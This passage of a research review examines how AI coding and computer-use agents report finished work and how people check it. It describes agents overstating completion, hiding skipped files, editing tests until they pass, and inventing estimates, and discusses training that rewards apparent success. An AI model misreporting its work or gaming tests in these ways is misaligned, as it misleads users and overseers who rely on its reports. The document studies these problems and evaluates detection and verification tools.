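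Yang and colleagues also drew a separate sample of 435 reports, without regard to complaints, and had people do the judging that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model had done badly. One researcher compared each report with the log and the earlier conversation, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%, and two or more in 100. (The resemblance to the 37% from OverclaimBench is a coincidence. There it was the share of reports that were right to admit no gap.)

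"Unfaithful" covers claims that go beyond the evidence as well as those the evidence contradicts, so some of them may have been true. A claim did not count as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test. Yang and colleagues caution that 37.24% is the rate in their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. The developers in SWE-chat volunteered to publish their logs and worked in public repositories, so company projects could differ. Tang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the three studies do not independently confirm one another.

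### A better automated check

Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, which has OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the log. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and the baseline caught 60%. About 9% of the claims FaithDetector flagged were actually faithful, compared with 21% of those the baseline flagged.

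These rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in the reports were unfaithful. Since most were sound, a user who distrusted every claim would waste a lot of effort, so a tool that points to the doubtful ones would help.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch, which the baseline missed. FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent had never checked whether the file existed. The researchers counted this as a false alarm because the command normally creates that file.

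FaithDetector agreed with human labels far better than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge did, but the two systems used different models and were tested on different claims, so the comparison doesn't show why. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share some errors with the detector. Nobody has yet tested whether FaithDetector's alarms change what users accept. The same question applies to designs that show users the supporting evidence directly.

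### Results from the companies that make the models

Smyth and colleagues note that AI companies have begun to measure false completion claims. Anthropic scores them in its reports on its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic.

One such measurement seems much more favorable than OverclaimBench's. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic asked models to summarize a coding session in which tests were failing and features were missing. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

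In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 hid or denied the gap in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews (75%). The most likely reason for the contrast is that a failed test leaves an error message that the model only has to pass on, while an unopened file leaves none. To report the gap, the agent has to compare what it read with what it was supposed to read. If so, a model can be very good at reporting failures it has seen but poor at reporting work it skipped. No experiment has compared the two directly.

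Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5, and the latest version dates from November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The OverclaimBench percentages may not hold for newer models, but newer models won't necessarily do better. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, an intermediate version, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This behavior differs from overclaiming, but it shows that honesty can get worse from one version to the next. Smyth and colleagues also found that the more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more likely to admit the gaps they left.

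### Why agents might overclaim

Researchers' most common explanation is that training rewards apparent success. Developers train a model partly by having people or other models grade its attempts and reinforcing whatever earns high grades. If a grader sees only the final message, a report that admits to skipping 40 files may score lower than one that claims a complete review. Training would then teach the model to claim a complete review whether or not it had done one. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that working code and finished tasks are easier to reward than accurate reporting.

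There is some evidence that graders can encourage models to overstate their success. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI, which attributes its o3 model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what a tool would return. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

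Overclaiming could also arise even if graders never made mistakes. If every training task were short enough for the model to finish, doing the work and saying it was done would always go together, and training could not teach the model which of them mattered. The difference would appear only later, on a long and tedious task where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it. Smyth and colleagues present this as an alternative reading of their results. OverclaimBench cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict confident reports of unfinished reviews.

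Neither account explains why agents skip files. Smyth and colleagues point to experiments in which models trained on short tasks stopped early even when they could have continued. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention training that favors coherent stories and a habit of summarizing from the plan as possible causes of the drift toward abandoned plans, but they say their data cannot settle the question.

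None of these studies varied how a model was trained. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final message and one with a grader that also checks that message against the log, and compare how often each copy overstates what it did. The test would also have to measure how much useful work each copy reports, since a model can avoid false claims by reporting very little.

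After o3 made false claims, OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still hid or denied that the work was incomplete in 93.6% of the reviews they left unfinished. This doesn't prove the training failed, because nobody knows how those models would have behaved without it. The training also used impossible tasks, while the reviews were tedious but could have been finished.

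## How developers decide that an agent's work is finished

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 regular users of coding agents, and 41% said they often saw an agent report that work was done when parts of it were missing or broken. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, so developers need some other way to decide when they have checked enough.

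For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers about how they decide that an agent's work is finished. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All 17 developers used agents for professional work, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work, because developers elsewhere were wary of discussing confidential projects. Those 12 were on separate teams, and the other five described similar experiences, but most participants had generous budgets for running agents and gave them small tasks. The findings also rely on the developers' own accounts, which may differ from what they did.

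Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched an agent while it worked, so they did most of their checking afterwards. How much they checked depended partly on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code in larger systems, because his coworkers made decisions based on his knowledge of how those systems worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo. For much of the work between these extremes, developers used four shortcuts. The researchers did not count how many people used each one.

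### Four shortcuts

Some developers treated an approved plan as a stand-in for the work. One said he looks at the plan and objects if he dislikes something, but "I don't care what it does in between." Usage data from Claude Code suggest that people look harder at plans than at single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. In about 400,000 sessions analyzed for Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

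When developers read the plan, they have a good chance to catch a misunderstanding, which was the most common reason for stepping in given by developers in Wu and colleagues' survey. But they approve the plan before the agent carries it out, and in the recorded sessions described earlier, agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps.

Developers used passing tests as a proxy for correct code. One developer always has the agent run the tests and show him the results, because he can spot a failed test more easily than a fault in the code.

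Developers also expected to spot problems with a quick look. One developer scans the name and inputs of each function before he submits code, and questions any that seem unnecessary. He also compares the agent's closing summary with the reasoning it showed while working, to see whether "it did the right thing based on what it said." Both accounts come from the agent, so they can agree even if the code is wrong. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a participant relied on a comment in AI-generated code that described behavior the code did not have. Just over half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

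Finally, developers trusted the agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One said she usually has to trust an agent when it uses a library she has never worked with. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and they "looked legit." That would count as a full review in a survey, but with so little experience in Go, he could easily have missed an error. A third gives the same prompt to two agents and feels safer if they agree, but their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

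Lack of knowledge may limit checking more than lack of time. When Anthropic interviewed 129 participants in its Claude Academy about how they vet Claude's work, the biggest barrier was too little expertise in the subject, ahead of time pressure. In the 400,000 sessions, users who appeared to be novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Part of this gap may come from how success and expertise were measured. A session counted as verified only if it contained evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit approval, so a novice's session that produced a working program but no such evidence would not count. The model that rated expertise also considered what users asked Claude to verify.

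### What a passing test establishes

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the test's author expected. A green result means that every comparison in that run matched, for that version of the code and in that setting. For the login bug, the best evidence would be a test that enters an email address with a capital letter, fails on the old code and passes on the new. Passing tests are potentially the strongest of the four shortcuts because the result can depend on the code itself, regardless of what the agent writes about it. But a green result can still mislead in four ways.

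The test may never have run, as when the agent only searched the test files or when GitHub skipped a job. A developer who asks an agent for test results therefore needs the output of the test program itself.

The test may check the wrong behavior. A participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the example of asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write code for exactly that route when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop. A test of that one route would still pass, as would the login test with only lower-case addresses.

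The agent may have written or changed the tests that its work passes. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that developers rarely build a set of tests before they prompt an AI tool. The tool then generates the tests along with the code, so the tests aren't independent evidence. An agent that misunderstood the request can build the same misunderstanding into both. A worse problem, according to *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), is that models sometimes edit a test until it passes or write a side script that satisfies it, which leaves the real code untested.

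Tests can lose most of their value when they repeat the agent's mistakes. In the earlier illustration, 10 of 100 fixes were wrong. Independent tests caught 6 of them, so 4 of the 94 fixes that passed (4.3%) were wrong. If the agent writes the tests instead and repeats its own mistake in 4 of those 6 cases, 98 fixes pass and 8 of them (8.2%) are wrong. That is not much better than the 10% error rate with no tests at all.

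The tests may also leave out a property that matters, such as the speed of Leth's food journal. Maintainability is even harder to test, and 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

Several of the interviewed developers knew that the shortcut is only as reliable as the tests. One argued that nobody needs to look at the code at all if people review the tests, take full responsibility for them and make sure they capture everything the designer wants. The AI could then, he said, regenerate the code whenever the requirements change. *The Kitchen Loop* similarly calls for tests that compare outcomes with a real state of the world that the code's author cannot fake. For the login bug, that could mean logging in to a running copy of the site and confirming that the right account opens.

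This would guard against copied misunderstandings and doctored tests. It would catch a slowdown only if someone had set a time limit. It also moves the work from reading code to specifying behavior, which participants found difficult too. One compared writing a coherent prompt to writing a story.

### How common testing is

In a survey of agent users by Wu and colleagues, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff, which shows the lines that changed, and 38% relied on automated tests. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, so few used the record that would reveal whether the agent had reported tests it never ran. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones.

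Scientists who write code mention tests far less. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analyzed 527 written accounts from 2025, each describing one task and how the researcher judged the AI's output. Nearly all came from the United States, and most respondents used ChatGPT rather than a coding agent. Of the 506 accounts with enough detail to classify, these shares mentioned each check:

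| Check | Share of accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

Many respondents wrote that they had "tested" the code, but O'Brien and colleagues judged that this usually meant running it once by hand. The researchers counted a test suite only if the account clearly described one, so they may have missed a few. Respondents may also have left out checks they considered routine.

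These researchers often relied mainly on a program running without an error as their cue that the work was finished. That is reasonable evidence when the task was to remove an error message, and in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, respondents mentioned no other check. It is weak evidence for data analysis, because a script that averages the wrong column also runs without an error. Some respondents did much more, such as testing the code on a small dataset with a known answer.

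### Attention over the course of a task

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers from a large software company in the Philippines use Cline, a coding agent. Each engineer asked Cline for a script to find a particular sheet among the Excel files in a folder and copy data into a new workbook. A moderator took notes, and the engineers then answered questions about the session from memory.

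All four engineers were attentive at the start. Three checked the files in the folder before prompting the agent, Cline, and read its plan closely. Once Cline began writing and running code, two of them looked away from the screen until it produced results or asked a question. When the new workbook looked right, the engineers treated the task as complete. None could correctly say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

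These results don't show that what the engineers skipped did any harm. The agent produced the correct workbook, and a person can judge a spreadsheet without counting functions. One engineer noticed inconsistencies in an earlier version of the output and had the agent fix them. Checking the workbook was a sensible use of time for a single small job, though it would not show how the script handles a file with an unusual layout. The study covered four people and one task, so it can suggest a pattern but can't establish how common it is.

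A much larger experiment by Anthropic also found that people scrutinized an agent less later in a session, though it tested responses to permission prompts rather than finished work. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these requests early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated check.

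Ordinary users of Claude Code also approve fewer steps as they gain experience, but they intervene more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. In 17% of interruptions, however, users stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with checking its work. Neither the approval figures nor the interruption figures cover what users do after the agent reports that it has finished.

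The closest behavioral evidence on finished products comes from ordinary chats. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) compares 8,621 conversations in which Claude made no code, document, app or similar product with 1,209 in which it did. Users gave more direction when Claude made a product. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1).

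Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* offers one possible explanation, that polished outputs "may signal 'done' even when they shouldn't." But users may have checked the work outside the chat, by testing the code or showing the document to a colleague. Factual accuracy may also matter less for a page layout than for a legal question. The data cannot separate these explanations because nobody varied how polished the outputs looked.

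### Does trust predict checking?

In a survey of 153 chatbot users, most of them daily users, *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found no detectable relationship between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them before acting. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so the survey rules out a strong tendency for trusting users to check less, but not a weak one. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12 (interval −0.28 to 0.04). These results bear on completion cues because, if a cue reduces checking by raising trust, one might expect trusting people to check less.

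The survey measured trust and checking with one self-report question each. Two thirds of respondents said they double-check, which may partly reflect what they think a careful person should do. The sample was young and mostly students. More importantly, the trust question was general. Someone who is wary of chatbots overall may still skip a check when a particular answer arrives with a green mark, and comparing people with one another cannot reveal that.

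Other surveys also show that developers' attitudes don't reliably predict whether they check an agent's work. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, about the same as the 67% among everyone else.

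Among the researchers O'Brien and colleagues studied, confidence in judging the AI's output was unrelated to how many checks they reported (a correlation of 0.05) and more closely related to their confidence in the tool (0.33). People may therefore feel they have verified something partly because they trust the tool. But O'Brien and colleagues also cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less scrutiny of its output, so the evidence is mixed.

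### Necessary adaptations or missed errors

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the four shortcuts as "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations." Agents produce more than anyone can inspect, and people with limited time settle for a check that is good enough. At first, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as ways of coping. After returning to the interviews to examine why developers used the shortcuts, the researchers agreed to call them imperfect but necessary.

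Researchers who study overreliance judge a shortcut by the wrong results people accept when they use it, whatever their reasons. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe trusting an agent on unfamiliar work as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated systems. The interviews include no count of the errors developers missed, so they can't show which shortcuts are safe. Researchers could test this by planting errors in realistic tasks and comparing how many errors developers miss with each shortcut and how much time it saves.

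Both readings can be true of the same shortcut. Relying on good, independent tests is easy to defend, but relying on an approved plan is harder to defend once the work is done, because the plan looks the same whether or not the agent followed it. A developer who doesn't know a library may review the code slowly and find little, so skipping the review can make sense under the checking rule even though the risk of an error is no lower. Someone who knows the library could check the code much better, but only 21% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey relied on another developer to review an agent's code.

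Some developers also consider how they will check the work when they choose which tasks to delegate. Engineers at Anthropic said they tend to delegate low-stakes work and work that they can "relatively easily sniff-check on correctness." Most of the company's employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

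## Green check marks on a computer-use agent's results

Developers can run tests on an agent's code, but someone who asks a computer-use agent to work out the savings from a museum pass usually gets only an answer and a trace of the agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran three studies of how well people judge such answers. In the third, they added green check marks to the agent's results. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with AI agents.

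### The agent and its trace

The agent was Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain that a language model called the orchestrator writes a plan, which the user can edit and must accept. The orchestrator then assigns each step to a more specialized agent, such as one that controls a browser. The interface lists the actions under each step of the plan, displays the browser beside them, and shows a final answer at the end. It prompts the user for approval before actions that might be harmful or hard to undo.

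A progress bar shows how much of the plan is complete. The orchestrator decides when a step is done, so the bar is a cue produced by the model, like the ticks on a coding agent's to-do list.

Users had good reason to check Magentic-UI's work. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini model in 2025, it correctly answered only 27.6% of the questions on AssistantBench, a test that requires searching live websites. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took most of their tasks from this test or modeled them on it.

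### Errors that people let through

In the first study, participants checked an agent's work using its ordinary trace. They ran three tasks at once, as people might when they leave an agent working in the background. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect what the person and the agent achieved together.

| Task | Wrong outcomes | A typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
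| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 | An item was missing from the cart |
| Find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site and save them in a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a ticket price it could not find |

(The totals leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.)

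In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. As with Leth's counter of submitted web pages, the text described a success that nobody had confirmed. Here, though, the participant could have found the error by looking at the cart.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for a young visitor and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

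Some participants noticed a problem and accepted the result anyway. One received five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough." Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Four participants investigated only when something in the output looked wrong. That catches a missing file or an absurd price, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, which looks much like a real one.

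Mozannar and colleagues also report a study with 12 participants, nearly identical tasks and some of the same quotations. These were almost certainly the same sessions, so the report doesn't count as separate evidence, but it includes ratings of the interface. Magentic-UI scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and three quarters of participants found it easy to use. Based on the counts in the table, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong outcome.

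### Three shorter summaries

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of it. They tested these with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants imagined they were returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they didn't have enough information to tell.

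The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order. The citation design was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases. The requirements list, which the researchers call a specification, showed much less of the process. It listed the conditions a correct answer had to meet, with check marks next to those the agent had met. Below them were assumptions that could change the answer, such as that a family buying museum passes would not bring guests. In all three designs, users could click an item to open screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted. The full trace was always available.

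| Design | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time per output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements list | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

(The counts follow from the published percentages.)

The requirements list did best, but each design had its own three tasks, and some errors were easier to suspect than others. One wrong output for the requirements list was the claim that no gym within 200 meters of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offered classes before 7 a.m., which many people would doubt regardless of the display. One of the flowchart's wrong outputs was a link to the wrong set of dog genome files, which few people would recognize as a mistake.

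The scoring also differed between designs. "Insufficient information" counted as a correct judgment for both wrong outputs in the citation design, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. Participants spent more than two minutes longer per output with the requirements list, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may therefore have caught some errors more because of the extra time and the full trace than because of the list.

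### Why a reasonable process was persuasive

Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." Lee and See describe this kind of process information as a basis for trust. It can also expose some errors, such as a missing step that is visible in an outline of the process. In a search for hikes recommended by people with children, one participant rejected the answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

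An outline is much less useful when the agent plans the right steps but carries one out badly. To work out the savings from an aquarium pass, an agent should look up the ticket and pass prices and compare the totals. A summary with one box for each step can look the same whether the agent looked up every price or guessed one, so a user who approves of the steps has learned little about whether the savings figure is right.

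Participants also found evidence persuasive, even when it was incomplete. Four accepted wrong answers partly because the display showed supporting evidence. One wrote that there was evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of." When several screenshots supported one point, five participants did not look at them all.

On average, participants ranked the requirements list first and the original trace last for overall preference. But the eight who also ranked the designs by how well they would support checking put the original trace first. They seem to have valued its detail without wanting to read through it. One participant liked the requirements list because it showed what the agent had failed to find. This person said the flowchart and citations conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any."

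### The display with green check marks

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full trace with the requirements list. Each requirement now had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. A count of each kind of mark appeared at the top. The agent's assumptions appeared below the requirements, each with a short explanation. Users could click an icon beside a requirement or assumption to go to the highlighted evidence in the trace and screenshots. The researchers also added a short summary with citations and links to the websites the agent had visited.

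Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, four with this display and four with a version of the original trace. Half of the outputs in each group were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks appeared with each one, which they had not done when comparing the three summaries. Participants had about five minutes per output and could search the web freely. They judged whether each result was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

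The outputs came from real runs of Magentic-UI with GPT-5, but the researchers added the green check marks by hand. If the agent wrote that it had met a requirement, the researchers gave that requirement a check mark, even when the agent was wrong.

Such marks could mislead someone because an agent that miscalculates or stops searching too soon may still write that it has done what the user asked. The wrong outputs included both kinds of error. In one, the agent calculated that a group would save $195 with annual passes to a Philadelphia museum, when the correct figure was $265. In another, it named one member of Apple's board who met certain criteria, when there were three. One participant was uneasy about the check mark and said it made the system seem "100% confident."

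The table gives the difference between the displays as Hedges' g, which is the difference in averages divided by a measure of how much the results vary, with a correction for small samples. The researchers call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The intervals show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Measure | Original trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
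| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all outputs | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when correctly rejecting a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all outputs | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
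| Confidence when accepting a right output | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The largest effect was on people who accepted a wrong output. Their average confidence rose from between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident to almost "quite confident." The interval for this effect is the only one in the table that excludes zero, but it barely does, and it is so wide that the true effect could be negligible or very large. The calculation also treats the judgments as independent, although one participant could accept more than one wrong output. The researchers looked at several subsets of the data, so one of them could stand out by chance.

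### No more errors caught

Correct judgments rose from 35 to 37 with the new display, but the display did not help people catch two more errors. Although the published figures do not include the number of wrong outputs that people accepted, readers can calculate it from them.

With the new display, participants made 11 mistakes in 48 judgments. The paper reports no results for correct outputs that participants rejected, so all 11 mistakes must have been wrong outputs that they accepted. With the original trace, they made 13 mistakes. Their confidence when rejecting correct outputs averaged 1.50, with a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two ratings, a 1 and a 2. That leaves 11 of the 13 mistakes as wrong outputs that they accepted. Weighting the confidence averages by these counts also gives the published overall averages, 4.17 and 4.60.

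| Derived count | Original trace | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Participants accepted 46% of the wrong outputs with either display, so overreliance did not fall. The whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct outputs, which has some value, but a difference of two judgments could easily be chance. Participants also felt surer of the wrong outputs they accepted.

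The chance that a check finds an error (d in the checking rule) was 13/24, or about 0.54, with either display. The time a check takes (c) was an average of 12 seconds shorter with the new display.

The confidence ratings also became less informative. With the original trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right output than when they accepted a wrong one, so rechecking the answers they felt least sure of would have had a fair chance of finding mistakes. With the new display, people were slightly more confident in the wrong outputs they accepted (4.82) than in the right ones (4.71), so lower confidence was no longer a sign of an error. These averages come from only 11 wrong outputs per display, and a larger study might not find the same reversal.

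With the new display, 11 of the 35 outputs that participants accepted were wrong, or 31%. That share is high because the researchers chose a set of outputs in which half were wrong. If one output in ten were wrong, and people still caught 54% of the errors and rejected no right outputs, about 5% of the outputs they accepted would be wrong. But people who rarely see an error might check less carefully and catch fewer.

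### Confidence in a larger study

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in coding. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automated checks that participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

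Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident about the code they had failed to fix as about the code they had fixed. Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare versions with and without a passing mark, so their results don't show that the mark caused this confidence.

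These findings help explain how people can check a result and still miss the error. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

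In the check-mark study, nine participants tended to check calculations and four checked whether the screenshots matched the text, since those parts had clear answers. They could still miss errors elsewhere. For example, the agent could add up the ticket prices correctly but have the wrong prices. A row of green check marks might make such a partial check feel sufficient, although the study cannot show whether it did.

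### How to isolate the check marks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest only that incorrect green marks might have contributed to the higher confidence, because they were highly visible. The new display also had highlighted evidence, a summary, written requirements, assumptions and links, any of which could have raised confidence. One participant accepted a result after explaining that its planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. This resembles trusting a result because the process seems reasonable, which could happen without any check marks. The marks applied to separate requirements, so their effect may differ from that of a label that marks a chatbot's whole answer as reliable.

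An experiment could isolate the effect of the check marks by giving everyone the same trace, requirements, assumptions and highlighted evidence. Some outputs would have plain bullets beside the requirements, and others would have check marks that follow the agent's account, as in this study. If people accepted wrong outputs more often or more confidently with the check marks than with the bullets, the check marks would be the cause. Each output would need to appear in both versions, shown to different participants, so that differences in task difficulty could not favor one version.

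The wrong outputs should include some with only green marks and some with a yellow or red one. Averaging over both could hide opposite effects, because a yellow question mark may prompt a useful check and a false green mark may prevent one. The researchers would also need to record whether people opened the evidence for each requirement, to distinguish those who did not open it from those who looked and missed the error.

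Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which had 24 judgments of wrong outputs for each display. If false green marks raised the share of wrong outputs that people accept from 46% to 60%, researchers would need about 195 independent judgments of wrong outputs for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

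A further version could use marks from a program that checks the agent's work independently. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, the Universal Verifier. It lists requirements based on the task alone, before it examines what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and gives them precedence over the agent's claims. This could catch the missing item in the pizza order if a screenshot showed the cart.

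Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of recorded runs that people had also judged. It passed 1% of the failed runs in one set and 8% in the other, while an older automated judge passed 45% and 60%. But the verifier also rejected about a third of the runs that people considered successful. Its green marks would therefore be much more informative than marks based on the agent's account, but many of its red marks would be false alarms.

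Even the 8% figure should be read with caution, because the agent in that set rarely succeeded. The reported rates imply that annotators judged nearly four in ten of the runs the verifier passed to be failures. In the other set, where success was more common, almost all the runs the verifier passed were successes. The same verifier's green check marks can therefore be more reliable for one agent or kind of task than for another.

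There is some evidence that people respond to such a verifier. After seeing its verdict and scores, annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments about whether a run had succeeded. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, after the verifier had identified a failure the annotators had missed. The annotators were labeling data and had to say whether they agreed with the verdict. The procedure was not designed to measure how often users would follow the verifier when it was wrong.

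### The case for the new display

With the new display, people who correctly rejected a wrong output did so about 41 seconds (15%) faster, although the interval for this effect includes zero. Participants' comments fit the result. Half said the display made it easier to navigate a large amount of information. One had struggled to find a small detail on a crowded screenshot in the original trace and appreciated the highlighting. People can benefit from reaching the evidence faster even if the marks beside it are unreliable. *HANSEL* (2026) explores interactive evidence for web agents in more depth.

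The case for showing users the agent's assumptions is stronger, because the study could not measure the main benefit. It scored each judgment against a single correct answer, but users may want something different from what the benchmark expected. When Magentic-UI looked up prices, it consistently assumed the user was a Washington resident for a children's museum in Seattle and a nonresident for the Seattle Aquarium. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site required users to tick a box to claim residency. A family can correct a wrong assumption about where it lives only if it knows the agent made one.

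Participants valued seeing the agent's assumptions. One said that finding them in the original trace required a lot of reading, whereas the new display stated them clearly. Three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them for a task of their own. Unlike a green check mark, such a list gives users something to disagree with, and it doesn't require them to trust that the work is correct.

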